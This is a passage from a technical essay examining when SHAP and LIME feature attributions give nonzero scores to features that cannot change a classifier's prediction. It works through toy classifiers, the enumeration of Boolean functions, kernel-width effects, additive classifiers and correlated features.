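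This seems to be a problem with naive accuracy as well as with SHAP. The logical standard avoids the conflict. If the prediction differs from the average, some other input must have a different output, so some minimal set of feature changes must change the output. The features in that set are logically relevant, and giving scores to them alone can satisfy local accuracy.

In the toy classifier, however, *s* and *n* can both change the prediction, so scores of −0.200 for *s*, 0.234 for *n* and zero for the other two features would satisfy both requirements. SHAP's failure on that example therefore comes from how the Shapley formula divides the difference, given a value function that averages predictions, and not from local accuracy alone.

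### A score of zero for the only feature that matters

Small scores for irrelevant features would be a minor problem if they were always the smallest, as they are on the toy classifier. The two largest scores there, in absolute value, belong to *n* and *s*, so an explanation limited to two features would name exactly the right ones.

This doesn't work in general. Létoffé and colleagues give a regression example with two binary features in which the ranking is the wrong way round. Adding 1/2 to its outputs and halving the result turns them into probabilities:

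| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). When $x_1$ is 1, the probability is 0.75 regardless of $x_2$. Changing only $x_1$ raises the probability to 1. So $x_1$ is the only relevant feature by both the individual and the logical standard, and it is sufficient by itself.

With all four inputs equally likely, the average prediction is 0.625. It is 0.75 if only $x_1$ is known, 0.875 if only $x_2$ is known, and 0.75 if both are. The scores are

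$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.75-0.625)+\tfrac12(0.75-0.875)=0,$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(0.875-0.625)+\tfrac12(0.75-0.75)=0.125.$$

Adding $x_1$ raises the average by 0.125 when the coalition is empty and lowers it by 0.125 when the coalition contains $x_2$, so its contributions cancel and its SHAP score is zero. Adding $x_2$ changes the average only when $x_1$ is missing. SHAP's explanation therefore contains only $x_2$, the irrelevant feature. Keeping only the top-scored feature would not change this explanation, and a threshold above 0.125 would remove $x_2$, leaving no explanation.

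The relevant feature scores exactly zero only when the probability is 0.75, but the ranking is wrong for other values too. If we replace 0.75 with any probability $a$, the relevant feature's score becomes $\phi_1=(4a-3)/8$ and the irrelevant feature's becomes $\phi_2=1/8$. The irrelevant feature has the larger absolute score for every $a$ between 0.5 and 1. At $a=0.6$, the relevant feature scores −0.075.

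As in the toy example, it matters here that the output is the probability and not the predicted class. The predicted class is positive at every input except (0, 0), so explaining the class would mean explaining the either-or classifier. At (1, 1), neither feature alone could then change the output, and both would be logically relevant.

### All Boolean functions of four features

To see how unusual these examples are, Huang and Marques-Silva tested all 65,536 possible classifiers with four binary features and an output of 0 or 1. For each of a classifier's 16 inputs, they computed the exact Shapley values, with all inputs equally likely, and worked out which features were logically irrelevant. An output of 0 or 1 can count as a probability, so these functions are a special case of probabilistic classifiers as Albini and colleagues define them.

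| What happens at one or more of the 16 inputs | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 65,320 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 7,800 | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score while a relevant one has zero | 2,592 | 3.96% |

For only 216 functions, exact SHAP always gives irrelevant features a score of zero. One of these functions outputs 1 when an odd number of features are 1. Changing any one feature changes its output, so no feature is ever irrelevant.

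The percentages in the table make the critics' case look somewhat stronger than it is, because a function counts as a failure if it fails at just one of its 16 inputs. The second failure, in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, is much rarer when counted by input. It occurs at 105,184 of the 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, or 10%. In more than 1,500 of these, every irrelevant feature outranks every relevant one.

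The first failure looks no better when counted for each combination of function, input and feature. The feature is logically irrelevant in 816,512 of the 4,194,304 combinations, and Huang and Marques-Silva found that it has a nonzero score in 781,696 of those. The exact Shapley value is therefore nonzero in about 96% of the cases where it should be zero. A feature that is irrelevant at one input usually has an effect at another, and these effects rarely cancel out.

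An explanation that gives a logically irrelevant feature a nonzero score also violates naive accuracy, because every logically irrelevant feature is individually irrelevant. The third row does not imply such a violation, because naive accuracy never requires an explanation to name a feature. This row includes the switch classifier from the previous section, where the switch is logically relevant at (1, 1, 1) but gets a score of exactly zero.

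The enumeration gives every function equal weight, and most functions of four features are irregular tables that no one would expect training on real data to produce. It shows that the counterexamples are not rare among all possible classifiers, but how often they occur among trained classifiers is a separate empirical question.

### More features and continuous outputs

There are too many functions of twenty features to enumerate, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such failures occur however many features there are. The proofs build larger functions out of smaller ones, and one construction is easy to follow with a hypothetical lender as an example.

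Suppose the lender requires both an income and a deposit, but requires only an income from applicants in a special scheme. The lender refuses an applicant in the scheme who has neither. An income alone would reverse the decision. Leaving the scheme would never help, because anyone who meets the ordinary rule also meets the scheme's rule. Scheme membership and the missing deposit are therefore both logically irrelevant to the refusal.

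Membership still gets a positive score because it raises the average acceptance rate whenever the applicant's income is unknown and never lowers it, so no negative contributions offset the positive ones. For this example, Huang and Marques-Silva report scores of −0.417 for income (their first feature), −0.042 for the deposit and 0.083 for the scheme. The same argument works for any pair of rules in which one is strictly more lenient than the other, with any number of features.

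In another of their constructions, SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature first. In the smallest version, the output is 1 if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly one of the other three is 0. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0. Changing any one of the first three features makes it 1, while changing the fourth leaves it at 0. The first three features each get a score of −0.12, and the fourth gets 0.17. The fourth feature's score is positive, even though the output here is 0, because SHAP averages over other possible values of the first three features, and some of those values give an output of 1 when the fourth feature is 1.

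These proofs show that failures exist at every size, but not how common they are. Huang and Marques-Silva also derive a lower bound on the number of functions that give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score. This bound is close to the square root of the number of all functions. For four features it is about 250, but the true number is 65,320. As the number of features grows, the bound's share of all functions shrinks toward zero, so it cannot show that failures stay common. However, the gap at four features suggests that the bound is far too low.

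Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, answer the further objection that all of these classifiers have binary features and two classes. They give families of classifiers that have more than two classes or features with more than two values. They also defend their notion of irrelevance by connecting it to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that alter a model's output. When an adversarial example changes as few features as possible, every feature it changes is relevant.

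Létoffé and colleagues extend the criticism to continuous models, which lack the sudden jumps in output that might seem to cause the problem in the two-feature example. They describe a regression model that is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning there is a fixed limit on how fast its output can change with the input. It has two features, each ranging from 0 to 2, and a parameter $\alpha$, which we can take to be positive. The input to explain is again (1, 1).

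Whenever the first feature is 1, the output is 1, whatever the second feature is. The formula for the rest of the square has four pieces, but only the averages matter for the scores. If both features vary evenly over their ranges, the average output is $1-\alpha$ with neither feature fixed, 1 with the first fixed at 1, and $1+\alpha$ with the second fixed at 1. The contributions of the first feature are then $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$, which cancel, and the second feature's score is

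$$\tfrac12\bigl[(1+\alpha)-(1-\alpha)\bigr]+\tfrac12(1-1)=\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=1/4$, these averages and scores match those in Létoffé and colleagues' original two-feature example, before rescaling. A larger $\alpha$ gives the irrelevant feature a larger score but also makes the function steeper. Continuity therefore doesn't prevent the failure, and according to Létoffé and colleagues, differentiability doesn't either. The reason is again that a smooth function can be flat in one direction at the input and sloped in that direction elsewhere.

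### The difference from the average

The best defence of SHAP is that its scores are meant to divide the difference between a given prediction and the average one among the features, not to predict what happens when someone changes a feature.

The devaluation's score can be defended by imagining a person who learns the features of the toy input one at a time, in random order. Before learning any of them, the person should expect a probability of 0.566. If the devaluation comes first, the right estimate rises to 0.644, because devaluations make the event more likely when nothing else is known. Once the person knows about either the news or the housing market, learning about the devaluation no longer changes the estimate. The devaluation comes before both in a third of all orders, so the average revision over all orders is 0.026, which SHAP correctly reports as its score.

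Some users want to know how a case differs from the average. The applicant in the lender example might ask why the model rated them higher or lower than a typical applicant, and membership of the lenient scheme is a sensible part of the answer. The patient with the blood test had a different question, for which a score based on that comparison would be misleading.

Advocates of Shapley explanations have not always distinguished features that the model never uses from features that have no influence on a particular prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an early paper that promised a contribution of zero to any feature with no influence on the prediction. This is true of unused features, but most people would probably take it to cover every feature that has no influence on the particular prediction, and in that sense it is false.

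This defence is incompatible with Albini and colleagues' reading of the scores, in which features with a score of zero are irrelevant and the rest are reasons for or against the prediction. In the two-feature example, the person who learns $x_1$ first revises the estimate up by 0.125, and the person who learns it second revises it down by 0.125. The average revision is zero, so $x_1$ gets a score of zero even though learning it changes the estimate in both cases. The scores still correctly describe average revisions, but users cannot treat them as a list of reasons for or against the prediction.

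In a 2025 paper quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, He and Shaposhnik offer a different defence. They acknowledge that studies have found limitations in SHAP but point to its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its contribution to discoveries in science and business. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigor. Their reply is fair but limited, though a method can help find important features across a data set and still name the wrong ones for a single case.

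Huang and Marques-Silva report that NeurIPS, which had published the original SHAP paper, rejected their paper *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023. The rejection doesn't affect the counterexamples, which anyone can check against a table of eight or sixteen rows, but it is still debatable whether logical relevance is the right standard for a score of importance. The critics have since narrowed their criticism. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue that Shapley values still have a place in explanation, provided that SHAP scores are redefined.

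## Why LIME credits irrelevant and spurious features

Albini and colleagues proved their result for SHAP with a counterexample that readers can check by hand, but for LIME they relied on an experiment. They added spurious features to trained probabilistic classifiers and found that LIME's explanations gave these features weight. They report this in a single sentence of the main text, without giving the size of the weights. In a footnote, they explain that their findings about both methods rest mostly on running the standard software rather than on the methods' formal definitions.

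This shows that LIME does not guarantee naive accuracy, but it doesn't explain why. LIME fits its coefficients to a random sample of neighbours, so the weight it gives a spurious feature might be random error, which a larger sample would reduce, or bias, which would remain however many neighbours LIME drew.

*Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Rago, Albini and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a small classifier that predicts rain from temperature and air pressure, then uses wind, temperature and the rain prediction to predict whether someone will play outside. Wind cannot influence the rain prediction, but LIME still gave it a negative weight when explaining that prediction.

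### The toy classifier with unlimited neighbours

As the number of neighbours grows, LIME's coefficients settle at fixed values, and for the toy classifier we can work these out by hand. Suppose + and − are equally common for every feature, so a random neighbour keeps each of the input's values with probability 1/2. LIME multiplies the neighbour's weight by $e^{-1/2\nu^2}$ for each feature that differs from the input, where $\nu$ is the kernel width. This has the same effect as weighting all neighbours equally but drawing them so that each feature keeps its value with the higher probability

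$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/2\nu^2}}.$$

The features are still independent of each other, so the coefficient of feature $j$ in the linear fit is just a difference between two averages:

$$\beta_j=E_p[f\mid j\text{ keeps its value}]-E_p[f\mid j\text{ changes}].$$

Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as $\sqrt{0.75m}$ for $m$ features, but the lime package's code uses $0.75\sqrt{m}$. For four features, the code's width is 1.5 instead of 1.73, and neighbours with one, two, three or four changes get weights of 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 or 0.41 respectively. This makes $p$ about 0.555.

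The devaluation, *d*, makes a difference only if *n* and *h* have both changed to −, which happens with probability $(1-p)^2$. In that case *c* is + with a devaluation and − without one. This raises P(*e*=+) by 0.60 if *s* keeps its value and by 0.65 if *s* changes, or by $0.65-0.05p$ on average. The coefficient is therefore

$$\beta_d=(0.65-0.05p)(1-p)^2\approx 0.123.$$

The same method gives −0.383 for *s*, −0.154 for *h* and 0.469 for *n*. So LIME credits both of the features that cannot change the prediction, and there is no random error in these numbers. They prove the LIME half of Albini and colleagues' result without any spurious features, and because *d* and *h* are also logically irrelevant here, the proof doesn't depend on the stricter notion of relevance. (Using Garreau and von Luxburg's width would make *d*'s coefficient 0.131, so the discrepancy over the default hardly matters.)

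LIME's error on this input is also worse than SHAP's. LIME's score for *d* is about a quarter of its score for *n*, compared with about a tenth for SHAP.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested reporting how well the linear model fits, but here that would not reveal the problem. The linear model accounts for 82% of the weighted variance in P(*e*=+), and at the input itself it predicts 0.594, close to the true 0.60. Its predictions are wrong when a single irrelevant feature changes. It predicts 0.471 without the devaluation and 0.748 with an unhealthy housing market, but the classifier returns 0.60 in both cases.

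LIME credits irrelevant and spurious features for much the same reason as SHAP does. It also averages a feature's effects over combinations of values that don't occur in the input. The actual combination gets $p^{m-1}$ of the weight, which is 17% for the toy classifier, compared with 47% in SHAP. For twenty binary features, the default width makes $p$ about 0.511, and the share drops to roughly three in a million, compared with 10% in SHAP, even though LIME is meant to give local explanations.

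As in SHAP, the result depends on how common the other values are. If bad news is present 90% of the time and the other features are unchanged, *d*'s coefficient falls from 0.123 to 0.023, because LIME then rarely draws a neighbour without bad news.

Local accuracy doesn't justify these scores, because it doesn't apply to LIME. For the either-or classifier at (1, 1), LIME could give both features zero and still satisfy naive accuracy, but with unlimited neighbours and the default width it gives each 0.31. The logical standard justifies those nonzero scores, since both features are logically relevant there, but it doesn't justify LIME's scores for the toy classifier.

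### Kernel width

A narrower kernel gives more weight to neighbours close to the input, so it should reduce the bias. The table shows LIME's coefficients for the toy classifier at several kernel widths, again with unlimited neighbours. The last row shows how much the prediction falls when only that feature changes.

| Kernel width | $p$ | *s* | *d* | *h* | *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 0.500 | −0.381 | 0.156 | −0.156 | 0.469 |
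| 1.5 (default) | 0.555 | −0.383 | 0.123 | −0.154 | 0.469 |
| 0.75 | 0.709 | −0.388 | 0.052 | −0.127 | 0.488 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | −0.395 | 0.009 | −0.064 | 0.542 |
| 0.25 | 0.9997 | −0.400 | 0.000 | −0.000 | 0.600 |
| effect of a single change | | −0.400 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |

The default results are close to those in the first row, where distance doesn't matter. As the width shrinks, every coefficient approaches the effect of a single change. But *d*'s coefficient is positive at every width, because $0.65-0.05p$ is always positive and $(1-p)^2$ is zero only when $p$ is 1, which would mean the neighbourhood contained only the input. At a width of 0.25, *d*'s coefficient is about 0.00000007. The coefficient of *h* shrinks more slowly, because *h* matters once *n* changes, while *d* matters only when two other features change.

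For four features, a width of 0.5 looks like a sensible compromise. The penalty on large coefficients is harmless at the default width but distorts the explanation at much smaller ones. At a width of 0.25, a neighbour with one change weighs only 0.0003, so 5,000 neighbours carry very little information about any single feature and the penalty dominates the fit. The irrelevant features would disappear from the explanation, but in a typical run the penalty would shrink *n*'s coefficient from 0.600 to about 0.06 and *s*'s from −0.400 to about −0.04.

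With more features, even a width of 0.5 is too narrow. If LIME draws 5,000 neighbours for an input with twenty binary features, a neighbour differs from the input in ten features on average, and the closest one typically differs in two or three. At a width of 0.5, all 5,000 neighbours together weigh about 0.06, while the input itself, which the software adds to the sample, weighs 1. A regression with these weights can't produce anything useful. Because of how LIME draws neighbours, a user with many features therefore has to accept a wide kernel and its bias.

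A similar problem arises with images, because LIME divides each one into many regions and hides some of them at random. *Notes On XAI And Optimization* (2026), from the Italian association of financial risk managers (AIFIRM), reproduces a diagram by Rashid and colleagues that contrasts how LIME is supposed to work with how it works under random sampling when there are many regions.

The default width also grows with the number of features, whether or not the classifier uses them. Adding ten unused binary features to the toy classifier raises the width from 1.5 to 2.8 and *d*'s coefficient from 0.123 to 0.146, even though the classifier's predictions do not change. SHAP's scores for the original four features would stay the same.

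### Unused features and numerical bins

LIME scores unused features more accurately than *d* and *h*. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with the default sampling and weights, the coefficient of a feature that the model never uses approaches zero as the number of neighbours grows. For binary features, this follows from the formula for $\beta_j$. If the classifier ignores feature $j$, the two averages are equal at any width, because keeping or changing $j$ doesn't affect the prediction and LIME draws the other features separately from $j$.

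*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that, for a linear model, LIME's coefficients become proportional to the model's own coefficients as the number of samples grows, with a factor that depends on the feature's bins. For models that partition the input space, such as decision trees, the paper finds that LIME produces artefacts that can make its explanations misleading.

LIME's binning can give a coefficient of zero to a feature the model uses, even if it is the only one. Suppose a feature ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and the model outputs 1 if the feature is above 1/3 and 0 otherwise. LIME divides the range into four equal bins and, for an input of 0.4, compares the average output in the second bin with the average output in the other three. If LIME draws values evenly within each bin, two thirds of the values in the second bin, which runs from 0.25 to 0.5, are above the threshold, so the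 average output there is 2/3. The average outputs in the other bins are 0, 1 and 1, and their mean is also 2/3, so the coefficient is zero.

An input of 0.3 would get the same explanation because it lies in the same bin, even though the model outputs 0 for it instead of 1. The zero score doesn't violate naive accuracy, but the example shows that a LIME score of zero is poor evidence that a numerical feature doesn't matter, even with unlimited neighbours.

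Rago and colleagues' rain prediction doesn't use wind, and LIME draws wind separately from temperature and pressure, so the result about unused features implies that wind's coefficient is zero in the limit. The negative weight must therefore be random sampling error. Rago and colleagues ran LIME with its default parameters and a fixed random seed, so the weight is reproducible but still due to chance. With another seed, wind could just as easily have counted in favour of rain.

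Albini and colleagues' spurious features were presumably also unused, because naming a feature violates naive accuracy only if changing it doesn't alter the probability. If so, their experiment detected random error, and the bias on *d* and *h* is a separate problem.

### The size of the random error

The toy classifier contains an unused feature of its own, because the share price, *s*, has no effect on *c*. An explanation of *c* therefore contains both kinds of error:

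| Feature | Effect on P(*c*=+) of a single change | LIME's coefficient with unlimited neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0 | 0 |
| *d* | 0 | 0.136 |
| *h* | −0.40 | −0.353 |
| *n* | 0.25 | 0.453 |

With a finite sample, *s* gets a coefficient other than zero, because the neighbours that keep its value differ slightly from those that change it. By chance, one group may contain a few more cases of bad news, for example. The linear fit corrects for most of this imbalance, but not for the part of the classifier's behaviour that a linear model can't represent. The typical size of the error is roughly

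$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}},$$

where $N$ is the number of neighbours and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences between the classifier's probabilities and the linear model's. For *c*, $\sigma$ is about 0.08. With 5,000 neighbours, the typical error is therefore about 0.0023, or a sixtieth of the score that LIME wrongly gives *d*.

A probability lies between 0 and 1, so $\sigma$ can't exceed 0.5, and the typical error for a binary feature whose two values are equally common is at most about 0.014. The error can be larger if the input has a rare value. If only 1% of the training data had *s* at +, only about 50 of the 5,000 neighbours would keep that value, and the typical error for *s* would be about 0.012.

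Sampling more neighbours reduces the error slowly. Halving the error takes four times as many neighbours, and reducing it from 0.0023 to 0.00023 takes 500,000. The error will practically never be exactly zero, and the kind of penalty LIME uses doesn't help, because it shrinks coefficients without removing any.

This fits the results that Rago and colleagues report for nine classifiers. LIME gave a nonzero score to 100% of the feature-output pairs in eight of them, and to 95.3% in the ninth, Child, a medical network with seven features and thirteen outputs. SHAP gave a nonzero score to only 34.1% of the pairs in Child and 75.0% in Asia, a smaller network with two features and six outputs.

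I would not read the whole difference as LIME's error, though, because SHAP software sometimes leaves out features that matter.

Rago and colleagues changed the sixteen binary features of the Votes classifier one at a time and found that each had an effect. LIME scored all of them, while SHAP scored 80.5%.

### Thresholds, short lists and significance tests

Albini and colleagues count every nonzero score as a reason, which is a harsh test of LIME when the classifier doesn't use the feature. Almost any method that estimates scores from a random sample would fail this test, however good its estimates were. A reader who sees 0.002 for the share price and 0.453 for the news is unlikely to conclude that the share price mattered. The rule is fairer if the explanation lists only the features and the signs of their scores, because the share price then looks like as much of a reason as the news.

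A small threshold removes most of the random error. Rounding to two decimal places would make the share price's coefficient 0.00 in about 97% of runs. But *d*'s coefficient for *c* would still be about 0.14. Removing *d* and *h* from the explanation of *e* would require a threshold above 0.154, which nobody would know to choose without already knowing which features were irrelevant.

Sometimes no threshold can remove the irrelevant features and keep the relevant ones. In Létoffé and colleagues' two-feature example, only $x_1$ can change the prediction at the input (1, 1). LIME's coefficients in the limit are $0.75-p$ for $x_1$ and $1-p$ for $x_2$, where $p$ depends on the kernel width. At the default width for two features, 1.06, $p$ is about 0.609. The relevant feature then gets 0.141 and the irrelevant one gets 0.391, so any threshold that removes $x_2$ also removes $x_1$. The ranking becomes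 correct only at widths below about 0.51, less than half the default.

Short lists have similar limits. Ribeiro and colleagues' original algorithm picks a fixed number of features with the lasso, a regression method that can set coefficients to exactly zero, and then fits the final weights. Noise features rarely make the list if that number is small, but they have to fill the remaining places if it exceeds the number of features with real coefficients. The lime package lists up to ten features by default, so if ten unused features were added to the toy classifier, an explanation of *e* would normally list the original four features and six of the added ones.

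A significance test is a more principled way to handle random error than a fixed threshold, because it compares each coefficient with its own likely error. A user can get a rough version by running LIME several times with different seeds. The share price's coefficient for *c* would change sign in about half of the repeats, while its coefficient for *d* would stay close to 0.136.

That stability is misleading, however. With 5,000 neighbours, *d*'s coefficient for *e* is more than twenty times its typical random error, so it would pass any ordinary significance test, and more neighbours would make it even more significant. The test correctly shows that *d* has an effect on average across LIME's neighbourhood, but it doesn't show whether *d* can change this prediction.

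For a classifier with discrete features, it takes little compute to check whether a feature LIME names affects the prediction, by changing that feature alone and running the classifier again. This check catches both random error and bias. Rago and colleagues' own method makes checks of this kind, and for Child each explanation takes the time of fewer than 60 predictions, compared with 5,000 for LIME.

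## Conditions under which irrelevant features get a score of zero

For some classifiers, every feature with a nonzero score can change the probability, so changing each named feature in turn reveals no violation of naive accuracy.

Irrelevant features trivially get a score of zero when every feature matters at the input, because there are no irrelevant features to score. Any explanation then passes, even one with random scores. For example, the first classifier in the toy chain predicts *c* from *d*, *h* and *n*. At its four inputs without bad news, changing any one feature changes P(*c*=+), so no explainer can fail. At the four inputs with bad news, the devaluation *d* has no effect, so an explainer that gives it a nonzero score fails.

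If every feature affects the classifier's output at a given input, that input can't show whether an explainer gives irrelevant features a score of zero. In the sixteen-feature Votes classifier from *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers*, every feature had an effect. LIME correctly named all sixteen, but so would a method that always names every feature.

### Classifiers that add up one-feature terms

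A more useful condition concerns the form of the classifier. Suppose the probability of the predicted class is

$$P(C=\omega\mid x)=g\bigl(u_1(x_1)+u_2(x_2)+\dots+u_m(x_m)\bigr),$$

where each term $u_j$ depends on one feature only and $g$ is strictly increasing. Logistic regression has this form, with $u_j(x_j)=\beta_j x_j$. So does a naive Bayes classifier with two classes, which treats the features as independent once the class is known. Its log-odds are

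$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)}+\sum_j\log\frac{P(x_j\mid +)}{P(x_j\mid -)},$$

and the probability is a strictly increasing function of the log-odds. Boosted decision trees with a single split each also qualify.

For these classifiers, exact SHAP satisfies naive accuracy at every input if it fills in missing features independently of the known ones. The proof starts by assuming that feature $i$ has a nonzero score.

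1. The term $u_i$ is not constant. If it were, the output would not depend on feature $i$, so adding $i$ to a coalition would never change the average prediction, and the score would be zero.
2. Since $u_i$ is not constant, feature $i$ has some other value $x_i'$ with $u_i(x_i')\neq u_i(x_i)$.
3. Changing feature $i$ alone to $x_i'$ changes the sum, because the other terms stay as they were. Since $g$ is strictly increasing, the probability changes too.

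In such a classifier, the three kinds of irrelevance are equivalent as long as the output is the probability. Each feature is either unused or able to change the probability at every input. The proof relies only on SHAP giving unused features a score of zero, so it also works for any other method that does this.

LIME gives irrelevant features a score of zero when it draws an unlimited number of neighbours, including when the classifier is logistic regression or two-class naive Bayes. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) first showed this for a modified version of LIME. A real run draws a limited number of neighbours, so random error can give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score. If the classifier uses all of its features, none are irrelevant, so even a run with fifty neighbours meets the requirement, however poor its scores are.

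A feature that the model uses can still get a score of zero, which naive accuracy allows. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the SHAP score for a linear model as $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient, $x_i$ is its value and $\mu_i$ is its average. Someone of exactly average age therefore gets a score of zero for age, however large its coefficient.

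### Where the proof breaks

The word "strictly" is needed because the guarantee can fail when the probability stays constant as the sum changes. In the either-or classifier, the probability depends only on the sum $x_1+x_2$, but it stays at 0.9 when the sum falls from 2 to 1. SHAP then gives nonzero scores to two features even though changing either one alone would not change the probability. The same problem affects the predicted class of a logistic regression, which changes only when the sum crosses a threshold. The guarantee therefore covers explanations of the regression's probability but not of its predicted class.

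Very confident classifiers can lose the guarantee in practice. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, a computed probability becomes exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 37, and small changes to the input no longer change it. Naive Bayes can also give a probability of exactly 1 if its probabilities are estimated by plain counting. For example, if a symptom never occurs among the healthy patients in the training data, P(symptom | healthy) is zero, and the model gives any patient with the symptom a probability of illness of 1, whatever the other features are. Software usually prevents this by adding a small number to every count.

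The third step fails when features interact. Consider a logistic regression with two binary features and a product term, where the log-odds are $1+2x_1x_2$. The probability is 0.953 when both features are 1 and 0.731 otherwise. At the input (1, 0), changing $x_1$ does not affect the probability, because $x_2$ is 0. But if all four inputs are equally likely, SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 0.028, because knowing $x_1=1$ raises the average prediction from 0.786 to 0.842 when $x_2$ is missing. $x_1$ is also logically irrelevant here, since the only minimal change that alters the probability is changing $x_2$ alone. Statisticians often add product terms to logistic regressions, and a single one can remove the guarantee.

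Plain logistic regression also has interactions if we measure effects in probability. An extra unit of log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98. This is harmless because the effect shrinks without reaching zero. A model can pass even if each feature's effect depends on all the others. For example, in the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of features are 1, changing any one feature always changes the output.

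With three or more classes, the proof can fail even without interactions in the log-odds. The probability of one class depends on the combined weight of the other classes, and changing a feature can shift weight between those classes without changing their total. The table gives the predictions of a naive Bayes classifier with three classes and two binary features.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Class A | Class B | Class C |
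|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.583 | 0.083 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.700 | 0.033 |

At (1, 1) the classifier predicts A, with probability 0.400. Changing $x_1$ multiplies the weight of B by 1.5 and halves the weight of C. Because the two weights start out equal, their total doesn't change, and the probability of A stays at 0.400. When $x_2$ is 0, the weights of B and C are unequal, and the same change lowers the probability of A. SHAP therefore gives $x_1$ a score of 0.008 if all four inputs are equally likely. The changes in the weights of B and C cancel only if they are exactly equal in size, so this should be rare in classifiers with parameters estimated from data.

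### Correlated features

All of this assumes that SHAP fills in missing features independently of the known ones. Under this assumption, only unused features are guaranteed a score of zero. In the toy example, *d* gets a score of 0.026 even though the features are independent.

Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP fills in missing features conditionally on the known ones, so a feature the classifier never uses can get a nonzero score. Suppose a classifier outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Each feature is 1 half the time, and $x_1$ is 1 in 90% of the cases where $x_2$ is 1. For an input where both are 1, adding $x_2$ first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, while adding it after $x_1$ changes nothing. SHAP averages these two effects and gives $x_2$ a score of 0.2.

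| Known features | Average output, independent filling | Average output, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional scores are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.9)=0.3,$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(0.9-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.2.$$

Suppose a classifier's predicted probability equals $x_1$ and doesn't depend on $x_2$. Both features are 1 in the input being explained, and $x_1$ is 1 in half of the data. If SHAP fills in missing features independently of the known ones, $x_1$ scores 0.5 and $x_2$ scores 0. If it fills them in conditional on the known ones, and $x_1$ is 1 in only 10% of the cases where $x_2$ is 1, the scores are 0.7 and −0.2. The negative score makes $x_2$ appear to count against the prediction, even though the classifier never uses it.

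*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the extreme version of this example, in which the two features are always equal and each gets 0.25. A defender of conditional filling can reply that if the features never differ, fixing $x_2$ guarantees the output just as well as fixing $x_1$ does. This makes $x_2$ relevant on Cooper and Amgoud's approach, which considers only possible inputs. The reply fails when the features agree 90% of the time, because all four combinations then occur and $x_2$ is unused on any reading.

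This result is consistent with the Shapley rule that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing, because the rule applies to the value function and not to the classifier. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) states that a feature gets zero if adding it never changes the value of a coalition. Under conditional filling, adding $x_2$ to the empty coalition raises the coalition's value from 0.5 to 0.9, so the rule doesn't apply to $x_2$.

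Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, require a score of zero for every feature the model doesn't use. They call this requirement Dummy, and it is the same as Sensitivity(b). They show that conditional SHAP can violate it badly when the averages come straight from the training data. Suppose every feature value in the input is unique in the data, as is common with precise measurements. Any one value then identifies the input's row, so the first feature in each random order gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and the rest get nothing. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same score, whether or not the model uses it.

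Sundararajan and Najmi also tested conditional SHAP on data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of ten features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), yet conditional SHAP gave nonzero scores to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Averaging over patients with similar values instead of identical ones made the scores less sensitive, but Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear rule for how similar the patients should be.

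Their alternative, Baseline Shapley, replaces each missing feature with its value in one chosen reference input. It satisfies Dummy but does not guarantee naive accuracy. When all four features are − in the reference input, it gives *d* a score of 0.21 on the toy classifier, eight times SHAP's score.

The result depends on the reference input, though. A feature with the same value in the reference input as in the actual one always gets zero, so if the two inputs differ only in *n*, then *n* gets the entire 0.60. A reference input that differs in a single feature can never lead to a violation, because a nonzero score then means that changing that feature changes the prediction. Such an explanation is very narrow, but Sundararajan and Najmi recommend a milder version. For someone refused a loan, they suggest a reference input with the applicant's own age, so that age, which the applicant can't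 change, gets a score of zero.

### Describing the model or the data

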